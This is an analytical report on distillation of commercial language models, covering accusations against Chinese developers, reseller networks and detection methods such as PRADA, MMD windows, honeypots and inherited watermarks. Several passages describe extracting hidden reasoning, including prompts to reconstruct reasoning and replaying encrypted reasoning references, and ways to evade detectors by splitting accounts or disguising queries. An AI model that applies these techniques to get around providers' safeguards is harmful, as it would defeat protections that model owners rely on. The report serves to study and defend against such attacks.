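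On some models, an account can also no longer use reasoning blocks that an unlinked account created. This protects people who publish their logs and stops a distiller from moving its collected conversations to a new account after a ban. Anthropic gives no figures on how much distillation these changes have prevented, and the changes do not stop copiers from learning from the summaries.

### Harm to honest customers

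If a provider alters everyone's answers, every customer gets worse answers. Altering only suspicious accounts' answers limits this harm to honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. If one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches every distiller but also flags 1% of honest accounts, about ten honest customers would get worse answers for each distiller caught.

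Mistakes by these defences would be more likely to affect customers whose queries resemble an attacker's. Diao and colleagues describe a 2020 defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi that gives wrong predictions for inputs unlike the model's usual ones. Such a defence could be unable to distinguish a hospital with unusual patients from an attacker. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a request for a mathematical proof, which could come from a researcher or from a company collecting training data. Leaving out steps would hurt both, and the researcher might switch to a competitor's model.

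Supporters of trace rewriting can argue that it keeps the final answer correct, so a wrongly suspected customer loses only some clarity. This argument is reasonable for a sum with one right answer, but weaker for a proof, a legal argument or a medical explanation, where the reasoning is much of what the customer wants. None of the main tests measured whether people could still use the rewritten reasoning.

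Secrecy makes a defence's errors harder to correct. A customer whose account is blocked knows it and can complain, and a developer whose edited conversation fails Anthropic's check gets an error message. But a provider that quietly degrades answers can't tell customers without also telling the distiller, so an honest customer may conclude that the model is bad at the task.

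## What companies and governments report about distillation campaigns

Providers built these defences because they believed competitors were already collecting their models' answers in bulk. Most public evidence of this comes from the providers themselves and the US government. Their claims have grown quickly. OpenAI first complained about DeepSeek in early 2025, and in September 2026 Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges (requests and their answers) to Alibaba alone.

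### The first accusations

OpenAI began privately raising concerns shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). That month, OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details.

In February 2026, OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo's Reuters report, OpenAI supported the accusation by saying it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions and reaching its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests.

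Google reported around the same time that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. The campaign was small by later standards, and the OpenThoughts researchers had openly built a data set twelve times that size.

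On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The count for DeepSeek, the best known of the three, was lower than the number of judgements its own V3 model had made to train a single reward model.

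Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, metadata (technical details sent with each request) and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata in the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests was consistent with its public product plans. While MiniMax was still collecting answers, Anthropic released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

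The White House accused Chinese companies in general terms in April, and a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

### Alibaba, Kimi K3 and the September reports

In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of the largest campaign it had found. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a letter seen by Reuters. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, reports 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. If every account was active throughout, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy customer might send.

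Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. CyberScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon accused the company of distilling Anthropic's models. He also accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

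On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory called *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

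The agencies list the models that each company allegedly used. They say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and that StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4's coding and agent skills. CyberInsider reports that the entry for Z.AI covers billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended its accusations to seven Chinese developers. The table combines its public counts, which are all minimums.

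| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Published (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | Not given | 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | June |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | September |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | September |
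| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | September |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their counts can't be added. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account. Anthropic gave no new count for MiniMax and no count at all for SenseTime, the seventh company.

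OpenAI followed on September 30 by accusing Moonshot. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI noticed low-level activity on July 1, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a core cluster of the activity, but that it didn't know whether all the activity was connected.

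### Transfer stations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Developers there can get access through a reseller called a transfer station. It forwards their requests from an account that appears to belong to someone in a permitted country and returns Claude's answers, so Anthropic sees only the reseller's account.

The reseller needs a constant supply of accounts. Anthropic says operators create thousands of them with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Lawfare describes forged identity documents and, where those fail, agents who travel to low-income countries to recruit people who can pass an in-person check. One network in Anthropic's February report ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

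Many customers of transfer stations, including professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, have nothing to do with distillation, but their payments help keep the system running. The operator can also mix their requests with distillation traffic, which makes a campaign harder to spot. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to work out which company was responsible for each part of the traffic.

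Some operators of transfer stations save the conversations they relay and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax set up its own transfer station through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offers only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect training data. A developer that buys transcripts doesn't need to query Claude, so blocking its accounts wouldn't stop it from getting Claude's outputs.

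According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the six companies also gained access through cloud platforms, through services that offer many developers' models, and through premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among teams. When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers to detect whether a provider had deliberately degraded them, which would help the companies get around that defence.

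### Getting a model to write out its reasoning

Several campaigns tried to get around the providers' decision to hide reasoning traces. In the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic reported in February, the prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Claude then writes a new explanation rather than revealing the hidden trace, but a student model can still train on it. Anthropic says Alibaba later added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering, and saved the results as fine-tuning examples.

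One developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Another developer asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used a more direct method, saving the coded reference to hidden reasoning that Claude's API returns, starting a new conversation with it, and getting Claude to turn it back into the full text. OpenAI described essentially the same attack on its own models, in which the operators copied encrypted reasoning into a second conversation and asked the model to transcribe it. The academic researchers who recovered hidden reasoning from three companies' APIs in August confirmed that such attacks could work, but did not establish who had used them.

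### Grading, cleaning data and answering other companies' customers

A copier can also use a model's judgements. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against grading criteria so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions in forms that would pass censorship. Anthropic thinks the aim was to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

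Zhipu used Claude to judge other models' outputs and to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the cleaning process over ten days in June. For a project on hacking skills, Zhipu collected answers mainly from another American company's model and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade them. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried Claude Fable but gave up because of its safeguards. This account is favorable to Anthropic's product, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows why Zhipu switched.

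Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts over ten days, while DeepSeek selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools. Anthropic also says both companies saved exchanges for training.

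The relayed requests included live passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude to make training data, but didn't return Claude's answers to the customers. Most of the replaying began just as a free trial of one of Xiaomi's models was ending, which led Anthropic to suggest that Xiaomi had offered the trial to attract conversations worth copying.

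Customers could help check the claim about substituted answers. Some will have saved the answers they received in July, and they could compare them with the real model's answers where DeepSeek had published the weights of the model it was supposedly running.

### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders can't check most of the other claims, because the companies haven't released the raw logs. OpenAI told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons", and its public post gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since a distiller who knew how OpenAI had identified it could avoid the same mistake, but it means readers have to trust a company that is accusing its competitor.

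The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic used its February post to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips, and OpenAI addressed its memo to lawmakers who set policy on China. The advisory may not be independent confirmation either, because OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Even SCSP, which wants stronger protection for American models, warns that Anthropic's counts are unverified allegations.

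The companies probably didn't invent the campaigns. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, and both describe Moonshot using the same unusual attack. Their accounts aren't fully independent, because they share information about such attacks, but each described traffic on its own service. Large-scale collection is better supported than the exact number of exchanges for each company.

Those numbers also cover more than training data. Anthropic labels all 151 million Alibaba exchanges as distillation, although it says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research infrastructure. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the customer exchanges it relayed, but it is unclear how many it used. An employee who uses Claude through a transfer station to fix a bug breaks Anthropic's rules but isn't necessarily distilling the model.

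Traffic normally shows only that someone collected answers. Anthropic may have seen more in a few cases, since it says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. It also says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on the transcripts. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how good those models would have been without Claude's answers.

The agencies say in their advisory that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3, but Anthropic's report doesn't confirm this. Anthropic says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, and that only one distillation case in its report involved a Fable or Mythos model. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. Moonshot could have obtained Fable's answers through resellers or by routes that only the agencies know about.

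### Dates in the advisory that don't fit

The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. It later released new versions of both, so for each American model the table shows the first version that came out at least a month later.

| American model in the advisory | Released | First V3 or R1 version at least a month later |
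|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

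(The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are probably the GPT-4.1 mini and nano models of April 2025.)

Later versions could therefore explain why every model is on the list, but not the dates. DeepSeek can't have used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because none of them was publicly available then. The simplest explanation is that the agencies meant late 2025. The agencies also don't distinguish between versions, and describe R1 only as a model from early 2025.

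This matters for their claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small version of GPT-4o came out early enough to have contributed to that model. DeepSeek's V3 report had also said that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

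The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. The dates would fit MiniMax's M2.1, which came out in December. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a permissive licence, so using its outputs would normally be authorised.

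These errors suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly, but they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen. The dates are among the few details in the advisory that outsiders can check.

### Replies from the accused companies and from China

DeepSeek gave its fullest public explanation in its peer-reviewed paper on R1, published in September 2025, before most of these accusations. It acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs in the final stage of pretraining. In testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Mahmood said that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack and cited the paper as describing the use of external data. Learning from AI text found on the web is different from organised querying, but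 one does not rule out the other.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered Chen and Zhang's request for comment on the June letter when the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published their article. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute for the AI industry, who said that distillation is a widely used compression technique and that Anthropic wanted to protect its monopoly.

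The Chinese government has answered more directly. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander". After the accusation about Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the US had no actual evidence and no legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). It credited Chinese progress to years of basic research, and said that some Chinese models already led the world and others came out very soon after their American rivals.

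The argument about timing has some merit. Training a large model takes months, so a developer can't build one from scratch on the answers of a model released a few weeks earlier. But developers often add distilled text at a later stage of training, which can be quick, as the *s1* experiment showed. And if Anthropic is right, MiniMax redirected its campaign to a new model within a day. World-leading results in some areas are stronger evidence of original work, since a student model that only imitated its teacher would be unlikely to surpass it.

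In response to the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies provided no evidence. The US agencies and Anthropic agree that distillation itself is legitimate, but the ministry's defence doesn't address the alleged use of false identities and stolen payment cards, which would be fraud whatever the technique.

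At least one large Chinese developer, ByteDance, reportedly avoided distilling competitors' models. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress as a result.

### Distillation by American developers

In its July statement, China's Ministry of Commerce also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none. Some American companies and researchers do this openly, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to train models on its outputs. The ministry's comparison would be fairer if an American company had broken a Chinese company's terms or hidden its identity.

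American academics have also trained models on the outputs of American companies' closed models, as in the Alpaca and *s1* projects. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, which is partly why the Alpaca researchers at Stanford restricted their model to academic research. Both projects published their methods and used far fewer answers than the campaigns Anthropic describes.

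American companies also disagree about how seriously to take the accusations. Qué!'s *OpenAI acusa a Kimi de destilación* (2026) reports that Nvidia described the practice as "competition". Nvidia sells the chips that both sides use for training, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

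## Detecting extraction in API traffic

A provider can ban copiers or degrade their answers only if it can tell them from ordinary customers. A single request is rarely enough to identify a copier, so detectors look for patterns across many queries. Copiers can weaken those patterns by splitting the work among accounts or mixing it with ordinary requests. Karchmer's theorem rules out provable security for some defences that rely only on monitoring queries, but a detector can still catch copiers who disguise their queries badly.

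### Distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) detects extraction from the artificial queries that attacks of the time relied on. The attack on MetaMind, for example, made new images by changing each pixel's value in an old one by a fixed amount. If all 784 pixels of a digit image change by 0.1, the new image is always 2.8 away from the old one (0.1 × √784). The distances between an honest client's images vary, roughly following a normal distribution, or bell curve.

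For each new query, PRADA finds the most similar earlier query from the same client that got the same label, and records the distance. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes outliers and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

$$W=\frac{(a_1d_1+a_2d_2+\dots+a_nd_n)^2}{(d_1-\bar d)^2+(d_2-\bar d)^2+\dots+(d_n-\bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the distances, sorted from smallest to largest, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the constants $a_1$ to $a_n$ reflect how a sorted sample from a normal distribution should be spaced. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed. PRADA raises an alarm if $W$ falls below a chosen threshold.

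The table shows how many queries each attack made before PRADA detected it.

| Attack | Digits, threshold 0.96 | Traffic signs, threshold 0.87 | Traffic signs, threshold 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Juuti and colleagues, shifted pixels | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| Juuti and colleagues, changed colours | – | 550 | 440 |
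| False alarms | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

The 0.1% false-alarm rate excludes one kind of honest client, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. These pictures are unusually similar, so they set off many false alarms at the stricter threshold. The rate also applies to each batch of 50 queries. If the batches were independent, a client that sent 6,000 queries would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm.

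Juuti and colleagues also worked out how an attacker could evade PRADA by adding dummy queries that restore the bell curve. This would take three to ten dummy queries for every attack query, and probably more in practice, because the researchers calculated the distances needed without finding images that produced them. An attacker could evade PRADA more easily by spreading the queries over enough accounts, since it examines each client separately.

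Some later attacks evaded PRADA without any dummy queries. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA relies on a malicious account mixing images from clearly different sources, as the older attacks did. The KnockoffNets attack can instead send ordinary pictures from one unrelated collection, such as photographs of clothes sent to a digit classifier. *ES Attack* (2020) presents an attack that generates its images from random noise. PRADA detected none of the attack's 300,000 queries, and the paper also describes PRADA as too slow for a commercial service.

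### Comparing batches of text

PRADA transfers badly to language. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested the original method and found that it raised alarms on 51.6% of query streams from normal users and 49.0% of those from attackers.

Their own detector doesn't judge queries one at a time. It takes a window of 1,500 incoming queries, turns each into an embedding, and compares the whole window with batches of past traffic that the provider believes to be honest. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

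$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar k_{XX}+\bar k_{YY}-2\,\bar k_{XY}$$

$\bar k_{XX}$ is the average similarity between two queries in the past traffic, $\bar k_{YY}$ is the average within the new window, and $\bar k_{XY}$ is the average between a past query and a new one. If the past traffic and the new window contain the same mix of queries, all three averages are about equal and $\bar k_{XX} + \bar k_{YY} - 2\bar k_{XY}$ is near zero. If the averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, the result is 0.20. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of honest traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

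Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairs of attack and normal traffic. The attacks used medical questions, reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal traffic included film reviews, news articles and real people's medical conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm for different attacker shares of the window. The researchers adapted the older detectors to text.

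| Detector | False alarms | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | 100% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Average distance from normal traffic (Mahalanobis) | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Share of similar pairs (SEAT) | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mixing in honest queries makes an attack harder to detect because MMD² shrinks with the square of the attacker's share. In the example above, MMD² falls from 0.20 to 0.002 when the attack makes up a tenth of the window, and to 0.0005 when it makes up a twentieth. Larger windows help detection by reducing random variation. On five of the pairs, the detection rate at a 5% attacker share rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

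The same arithmetic applies when a copier uses many accounts. The provider can pool their traffic into one window, but unless it already suspects which accounts belong together, most of the queries in the pool will come from honest users. An alarm also flags the whole window, so the provider still has to find the accounts responsible.

Attackers can choose queries that look more like normal traffic, but this can make the copied model less accurate. In one test, it lowered detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70% and the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. Liu and colleagues note that a stronger attacker might do better, for example by paraphrasing.

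A more serious problem is that the past traffic may already contain attacks. When attacks made up 1% of it, the detector caught 31.0% of windows in which 5% of the traffic was an attack, down from 59.7%. When attacks made up 5% of the past traffic, the detector caught only 0.3% of those windows, because they now looked normal, and it raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest windows. Providers say some campaigns ran for weeks or months, so clean records may be hard to guarantee.

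The false-alarm rate was also low because each honest window was a random sample from the same data set as the reference traffic. A real account belongs to one person or company, and a lawyer's 1,500 questions about contracts would look very different from a provider's average traffic. The experiments don't show how often the detector would flag honest accounts like this one.

### Leading the copier to useless knowledge

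In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) combine detection with a honeypot, a decoy that wastes an attacker's effort. They prepared 1,500 true but useless topics in each of medicine, finance and law. One medical example is humoral pathology, the old theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. They kept only topics that hardly improved a test model's benchmark scores.

When a session looks suspicious, the API adds a sentence to its answer that mentions a decoy topic. Some extraction programs pick their next question from the topics in the last answer, so they ask about the decoy. Each reply mentions more decoy topics, and the programs keep using queries on them.

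The defence identifies suspicious sessions with a simple score. With the published settings, the score for query $t$ is

$$s_t=0.20+0.15\,L_t+0.15\,K_t+\min\left(0.35,\;0.7\,\frac{t+1}{B}\right)$$

$L_t$ is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens, and $K_t$ is 1 if it contains a word such as "define", "explain" or "which". $B$ is the attacker's total number of queries, which a real provider wouldn't know. The defence activates when the score exceeds 0.6.

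Dai and Dong trained a small Llama model on 500 answers from GPT-4.1. The defence lowered the model's agreement with GPT-4.1 on a medical benchmark from 62.3% to 54.1%, and average agreement across five benchmarks in the three fields from 44.0% to 37.8%. Further medical tests showed that the effect depended heavily on how the attacker chose its queries.

| Source of the next query | Defence activated | Fall in agreement (points) |
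|---|---|---|
| Topics in the last answer | 91.2% | 7.8 |
| A fixed pool, most uncertain first | 81.2% | 4.4 |
| A list prepared in advance | 51.0% | 2.7 |
| Questions that resemble ordinary use | 15.0% | 0.9 |

The last figure has a margin of ±1.1, so it may be zero. A distiller that sends a large set of ordinary-looking prompts is closest to this case. Splitting the attack into sessions also helped the attacker, because the score resets each time. When the attacker also disguised its queries, agreement fell by 5.6 points with a single session but by only 1.1 (±1.4) with 20.

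Dai and Dong report that the defence flagged none of 8,242 honest benchmark questions, but its formula made a flag impossible. They tested each question separately, and a first question can't score much above 0.50, which is below the threshold. Their simulated 50-question sessions couldn't be flagged either, because the highest possible score there is 0.57. An honest student who kept asking long "explain" questions would cross the threshold after about 70 questions.

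Other results don't fit the formula. Its value can't exceed 0.85, yet the paper reports an average of 0.86 for attackers. With 500 queries, the value can't cross the threshold before about the 70th query, yet the paper reports that the defence activated at the fifth. These discrepancies make the detection figures hard to rely on, although a honeypot could work with a different detector.

### Why most flags can be wrong

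When fraud is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than fraudulent ones. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 are fraudulent, and a detector flags 95% of the fraudulent accounts and 0.5% of the honest ones. It catches 19,000 fraudulent accounts but also flags 49,900 honest ones, so only about 28% of the accounts it flags are fraudulent. To raise that share to 90% while catching as many fraudulent accounts, the detector would have to flag only about 0.02% of honest accounts.

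Adding a second kind of evidence helps more than slightly improving the first. For example, 80% of fraudulent accounts might share a payment card with many others, compared with 1% of honest accounts, regardless of how their traffic looks.

| | Fraudulent accounts | Honest accounts | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 20,000 | 9,980,000 | – |
| Flagged for their traffic | 19,000 | 49,900 | 28% |
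| Also share a card | 15,200 | 499 | 97% |

The provider now misses 4,800 fraudulent accounts instead of 1,000, but it can be much more confident in the remaining flags. Real signals are rarely this independent. For example, a company that pays for hundreds of employees with one card may also have them all run the same automated task.

A provider can't simply measure these rates on its own service, because it doesn't know how many distillers it has missed. Its legitimate traffic also changes, for instance when a new model attracts different customers, so a threshold can go out of date. Liu and colleagues tested stored query text and did not cover long conversations or requests from software that uses tools. Such software can send many similar requests for legitimate reasons. But a provider also has evidence that their detector doesn't use, including request times and account details.

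### How providers enforce their terms

Much of the practical work is therefore linking accounts. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* reports that Anthropic found accounts in one campaign sending synchronised traffic in identical patterns and sharing payment methods. Hundreds of customers rarely start and stop together, even though each account might have passed as a busy customer on its own.

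The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed, and for subscriptions with unusually high usage for their price. They also suggest that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

Rate limits raise the number of accounts a campaign needs. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts. A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have cut that traffic to 350,000 requests a day, or forced the operators to run 30,000 accounts. It would also have stopped many programmers in the middle of their work. The limit would hardly have affected an earlier campaign, which averaged 26 exchanges per account per day.

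Identity checks and regional blocks make each new account more expensive, but transfer stations exist to get around them. Stricter checks also turn away honest customers. Helen Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that AI companies had seen mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, and that they had to weigh prevention against easy access.

A single provider may also see only part of a campaign. Anthropic says resellers spread their traffic across its API and other companies' cloud platforms. The three agencies therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and services that offer several companies' models compare what they see. An IP address or payment detail from one company's banned accounts could help another recognise the same operator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun working together against copying, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are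 Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

### Conversations bought from third parties

Account monitoring works only if the copier sends the queries. A developer can instead buy conversations other people already had with the model, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that buying conversations remains hard to catch.

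Thousands of people wrote the queries in such a collection, at different times and for their own purposes, and none of them was trying to copy a model. A detector that compared these queries with normal traffic would therefore find no difference. Some conversations are also available for free. Gudibande and colleagues trained imitation models on conversations that users had posted online, and WildChat, the source of the normal medical traffic in Liu and colleagues' tests, contains a million conversations.

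The provider may still be able to catch the reseller, since an account that serves many unrelated people is likely to be active around the clock and to jump between subjects. But this pattern shows only that someone is reselling access, not whether the reseller keeps the conversations or who buys them. To identify the buyer, the provider would need the reseller's records, an informant, or evidence in the finished model.

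## Tests of whether a model was trained on another model's outputs

Some models call themselves by a competitor's name. When DeepSeek's V3 came out in December 2024, it often answered that it was ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of distillation, because a language model has no built-in knowledge of who made it. It gives the answer that its training data makes most likely, and on many web pages the answer to "Who are you?" is ChatGPT. Google's Gemini made a similar mistake in 2023, answering users who asked in Chinese that it was Baidu's chatbot, Ernie.

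A model that gives its own name may still have been trained on another model's outputs, because a distiller can delete every mention of the teacher from the training data with a simple text search.

### How a student inherits a watermark

A watermark gives the provider a clearer signal to look for. In a widely used scheme that Kirchenbauer and others published in 2023, the model uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a "green list" of, say, a quarter of the vocabulary, then adds a fixed bonus to the logits of the green tokens. If "big" and "large" each have a 50% chance of coming next and only "large" is green, a bonus of 3 raises the probability of "large" to 95%. The bonus changes little when one token is already almost certain, as in much code.

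Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If the lists cover a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary and a text of $T$ tokens contains $G$ green ones, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, about 25 of every 100 tokens in ordinary text are green. If 60 are green, $z$ is 8.1, which practically never happens by chance. Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no watermark.

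In such text, "large" repeatedly follows the same words, and a student trained on it learns that preference. The learned preference is usually weak. If 25.5% of the student's tokens are green, $z$ is only 0.1 after 100 tokens but 11.5 after a million. Tests for inherited watermarks therefore use far more text than tests of a single document.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, measured how much watermarked text it takes to leave a detectable trace in a model trained on it. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked pairs.

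| Tester's access to the student | Tester has the watermarked training text | Share of training data watermarked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Answers only | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Weights | No | 10% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Answers only | No | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

Access to the student model's weights helps because the tester can feed watermarked text through the student and check which token it predicts at every position. This recreates the contexts in which the student could have learned the watermark's pattern. With access only to the student's answers, the tester needed around 10,000 queries.

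A provider that has banned some suspicious accounts has the answers it sent them but doesn't know which ones the copier used, so it falls between "yes" and "no" in the second column. In a test with 5% watermarked data, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when 0.1% of the tester's saved text had gone into training, and below 10⁻³⁰ when 10% had. Logs from suspected accounts are therefore most useful if the provider has identified those accounts fairly accurately.

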